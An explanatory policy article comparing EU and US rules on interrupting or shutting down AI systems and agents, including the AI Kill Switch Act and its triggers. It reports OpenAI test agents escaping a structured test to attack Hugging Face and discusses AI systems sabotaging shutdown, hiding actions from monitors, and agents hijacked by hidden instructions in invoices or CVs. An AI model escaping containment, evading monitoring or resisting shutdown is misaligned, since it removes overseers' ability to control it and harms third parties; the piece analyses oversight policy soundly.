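A company that lists all its agents may still have no legal duty to be able to stop them, because shutdown duties come from separate rules. From December 2027, the EU will require that people can interrupt high-risk AI systems, and two bills in the US Congress would require off switches for the most powerful models. These rules cover whole systems, models or customer accounts rather than single running agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closer because its standards would cover revoking one agent's access, but most organizations would not have to follow them.

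### The EU's stop button

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can intervene or interrupt it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The Act suggests a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Suppose a recruitment agent has sent 140 of 300 rejection letters when an overseer notices that it ranked the applicants wrongly. A safe halt would hold the other 160 letters and keep a record of who had already received one. Abruptly ending the process might lose that record.

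The provider builds the stop button, but Article 26 requires the employer, as deployer, to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the employer has reason to think that the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, the employer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the national authority, without waiting for an order. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

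These duties apply to the system. If the employer runs ten instances and one has read a CV with hidden instructions, the Act doesn't specify whether stopping that instance is enough. That might be enough if the employer could show that the other nine hadn't read the CV and shared no memory with the first. An employer that can't tell its instances apart would have to suspend all ten.

National market surveillance authorities, which also enforce safety rules for other products, can investigate any AI system that they have good reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, and can ban or restrict it if the company doesn't act. That deadline suits defective products better than agents. An agent that acts every three seconds could take about 600,000 actions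 in those three weeks, so an authority would need to set a much shorter deadline.

The European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, such as the large language models that most agents use. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a model would affect every agent in the EU that depends on it.

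After the 2026 amendments, the powers and duties apply from different dates:

| Power or duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
| National authorities' powers over dangerous AI systems | August 2, 2026 |
| Stop button and duty to suspend, for listed uses such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| Stop button and duty to suspend, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

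National authorities can order a company to fix a breach of the Act, but the lack of a stop button won't be a breach until December 2027, and then only for high-risk systems. The manufacturer's invoice agent normally isn't high-risk, so the Act won't require a stop button for it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US government has already caused a shutdown without a law written for the purpose. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the order after several weeks, according to CEPA, a foreign policy research institute.

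The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would give the government a more specific power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The Department of Homeland Security would run the scheme through its cybersecurity agency.

A company would have to comply if it met three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
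- It offers that technology to others, for example through a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The manufacturer wouldn't qualify, because it uses its agents only for its own business, but a software vendor that sells agents built on another company's model might. The revenue test could exempt new models just when their faults are least understood. If the test is read strictly, the bill wouldn't cover a model released in March 2027 until 2028, because the model would have earned nothing in 2026. Homeland Security could close this gap, since the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

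Within the same 90 days, the department would have to issue rules requiring each company to maintain the ability to do four things:

1. Stop the system's inference, which means stopping the model from producing output.
2. End users' access to the system.
3. Suspend access for a particular "account, user, or use pattern" that the company or the department considers a risk.
4. Shut down the system.

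The third ability is the most precise, but it may still be too broad for one faulty agent. If the company with assistants for 200 employees reaches its model through one account, suspending that account to stop one subagent would halt all 3,000 running copies. The bill doesn't define "use pattern", which could mean something as narrow as repeated requests to change one supplier's bank details or as broad as all security testing by every customer. The bill sets only a minimum, so a company could build a more precise switch.

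The department must also consider requiring milder measures for when there is credible evidence of a risk. These include slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The bill's text would allow the department to decide against requiring these measures, although Lieu's office presents the ability to slow a system as a requirement in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

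### What would trigger a federal order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
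- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last kind could cover many incidents, even small ones. If hidden instructions in an invoice lead the manufacturer's agent to pay a thief $900, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a model over one stolen payment. But the model's provider might have to report the theft within 15 days of learning about it, and large providers could have to report thousands of minor cases.

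After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify affected users where feasible and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check compliance itself and report to Congress.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a request not answered by then counts as refused. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait a week for an answer. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order within 60 days of its issue. The bill doesn't let the company's customers appeal, even though the order may stop their agents.

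A company that broke the law could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. The larger fine would be severe for a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to shut the system down. The Attorney General could then ask a court to intervene.

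### An escape from a test environment

The bill may not fit either of the incidents that Lieu's office says it answers, the June order against Anthropic and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke out. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this problem and adds that the model was unreleased, whereas the bill concerns technology offered to others.

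A court might rule either way on whether the exclusion still applied after the agents escaped. The government could argue that it didn't, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's production systems weren't part of one. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

A separate difficulty is that the bill may not cover the unreleased model, which most of the agents ran on. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offered to customers. The government could argue that once a company qualifies because of one product, its duties cover all its systems above the $100 million threshold. The bill's wording allows that reading but doesn't settle the question.

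A clear law would have required OpenAI to report the incident, and it would have let the government order a wider halt if OpenAI had refused to stop its own tests. It would still have come too late to help Hugging Face, which locked the agents out a week before OpenAI connected them to the attack. Congress could close the gap by ending the exclusion as soon as a system under test gains unauthorized access to anything outside the test environment.

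The bill also wouldn't have authorized the June order if the government's only concern was that Anthropic's models could hack, because the emergency power applies only after an incident has happened.

### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the US to have a way to shut it down but let the developer decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The switch Kennedy describes applies to the whole model.

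On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked the request but didn't defeat the bill. He said an open-ended rule could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

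The House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may improve in the new Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November and chose Lieu for a House leadership post. However, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) notes that President Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. It adds that AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties cooperate.

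| Rule | Who must be able to stop the AI | Who else can order it | Smallest target named |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on high-risk systems | Deployer's overseers, using controls the provider built | National authorities | System |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Model provider | European Commission | Model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies that offer powerful AI systems | Secretary of Homeland Security | Account, user or use pattern |
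| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies that sell advanced models | Nobody | Model |

### What a provider and its customer can each stop

Both US bills give the job of switching agents off to companies that may not know which agent is at fault. Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent and sales assistant use the same model through one account. The model provider might guess from the text of the requests which ones concern invoices, but it doesn't have the manufacturer's inventory and can't see what the agents' tools did after each response. To be sure of stopping the invoice agent, it would have to cut off the sales assistant too.

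The manufacturer can see which agent made the payment and block that agent's requests at the tool server, but it can't repair the model or find out whether the same fault has appeared at other companies. If a software vendor is between the manufacturer and the provider, the provider may see only the vendor's account, and suspending that account could cut off thousands of the vendor's customers.

The June order cut off every user because the government asked for a distinction Anthropic couldn't make. An order to stop "the agent that attacked the hospital" could also cut off every user if the provider can't tell which agent that is.

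One remedy would be for customers to attach an agent identifier to every request. The provider could then block one agent without knowing its purpose, and tell the customer which identifier to investigate. The customer's gateway should add the identifier, since a faulty agent might change or omit it. A customer could hide how many agents it has by using random identifiers and keeping the key to them.

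Contracts could also state which party is responsible for stopping which system. Article 25 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access the providers need. The provider of a recruitment agent could use such an agreement to secure a contact who can act at night and a way to suspend one employer's access. Based on its text or its sponsor's description, neither US bill gives customers a matching duty to identify their own agents.

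### Should a government be able to order a shutdown?

The main argument for government power is that a company may wait too long to stop its own product. Suppose halting a faulty model would cost its developer $10 million. Leaving it running would cause $100 million in harm if the fault is real, but the developer would have to pay only $20 million of that. If nobody else loses money from the halt, it is worthwhile for society once the probability of a real fault exceeds 10%, but it saves the developer money only once that probability exceeds 50%. Making the developer liable for the full harm would remove this difference, but victims may not be able to prove their losses or find out who caused them.

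Supporters also argue that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their models. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring that ability. Kennedy's bill would also require it, and the poll as described doesn't show how many voters want the government to control the off switch.

Another argument is that the government already uses such power under unsuitable rules. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's view that the US has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export control law covers access to a model. H.R. 9917 would at least provide defined triggers, a report to Congress and court review, but it would not stop a future administration from using export law again.

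Critics of the bill can point to the same order as a warning about **mistakes**. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings behind the order and thought they involved ordinary questions that defenders would ask. R Street, which generally favors limited government, argues that every model has vulnerabilities and asks whether the government may now switch off a lab whenever one is found. The bill partly addresses this concern, because a vulnerability alone isn't a covered incident. Its appeal process offers less protection, because the official who issued the order is the first to reconsider it. The damage from a mistake would be limited if orders expired after a few days unless a judge renewed them.

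Mandatory testing by qualified third parties could also give officials firmer evidence to act on than one company's or one researcher's account. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such testing two days before the June order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

Even a justified order could **disrupt critical services**. CEPA argues that the June order hurt the people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises similar concerns about businesses that depend on a model. If a hospital used a suspended model to schedule operations, an order meant to protect the public could put patients at risk. The bill's milder measures address this concern well, especially moving work to an earlier version, but a backup helps only if the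 hospital has tested it. The bill requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the only stated limit on emergency orders is that the action be proportionate.

**Political misuse** is harder to prevent. The president can fire the Secretary of Homeland Security and both officials the Secretary must consult. A president who wanted to punish an AI company could press all three to find that a loss of control had occurred, and the bill's broad definition would make that easier. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asked who may use such a switch and on what evidence, and called export control the least accountable instrument available. Congress could require a judge's approval within a day or two and define more narrowly which incidents justify an order. Kennedy's approach avoids the danger because it gives the government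 no switch, but it leaves the decision with the company that profits from the model.

As Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, it remains unclear who would trigger these switches, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified. The case for government power is strongest when an AI system is harming outsiders and its developer can't or won't stop it. The government could then order the suspect accounts shut off first and widen the order only if the harm continued. The case is much weaker when the only evidence is that a model might be misused.

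A developer cannot recall **public weights**, even if ordered to, because anyone with a copy can keep running the model. H.R. 9917 covers companies that offer AI through a hosted service or similar mechanism, so it might not apply to a developer that only published weights. This could encourage some companies to publish their weights.

Rep. Ted Lieu said in an August interview that advanced models with closed weights were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A switch for those models would be useful even if it couldn't reach other models. For an agent that runs on a downloaded model, a government would have to send its order to whoever controls something else the agent needs, such as the company that rents out the server or the bank that holds the account.
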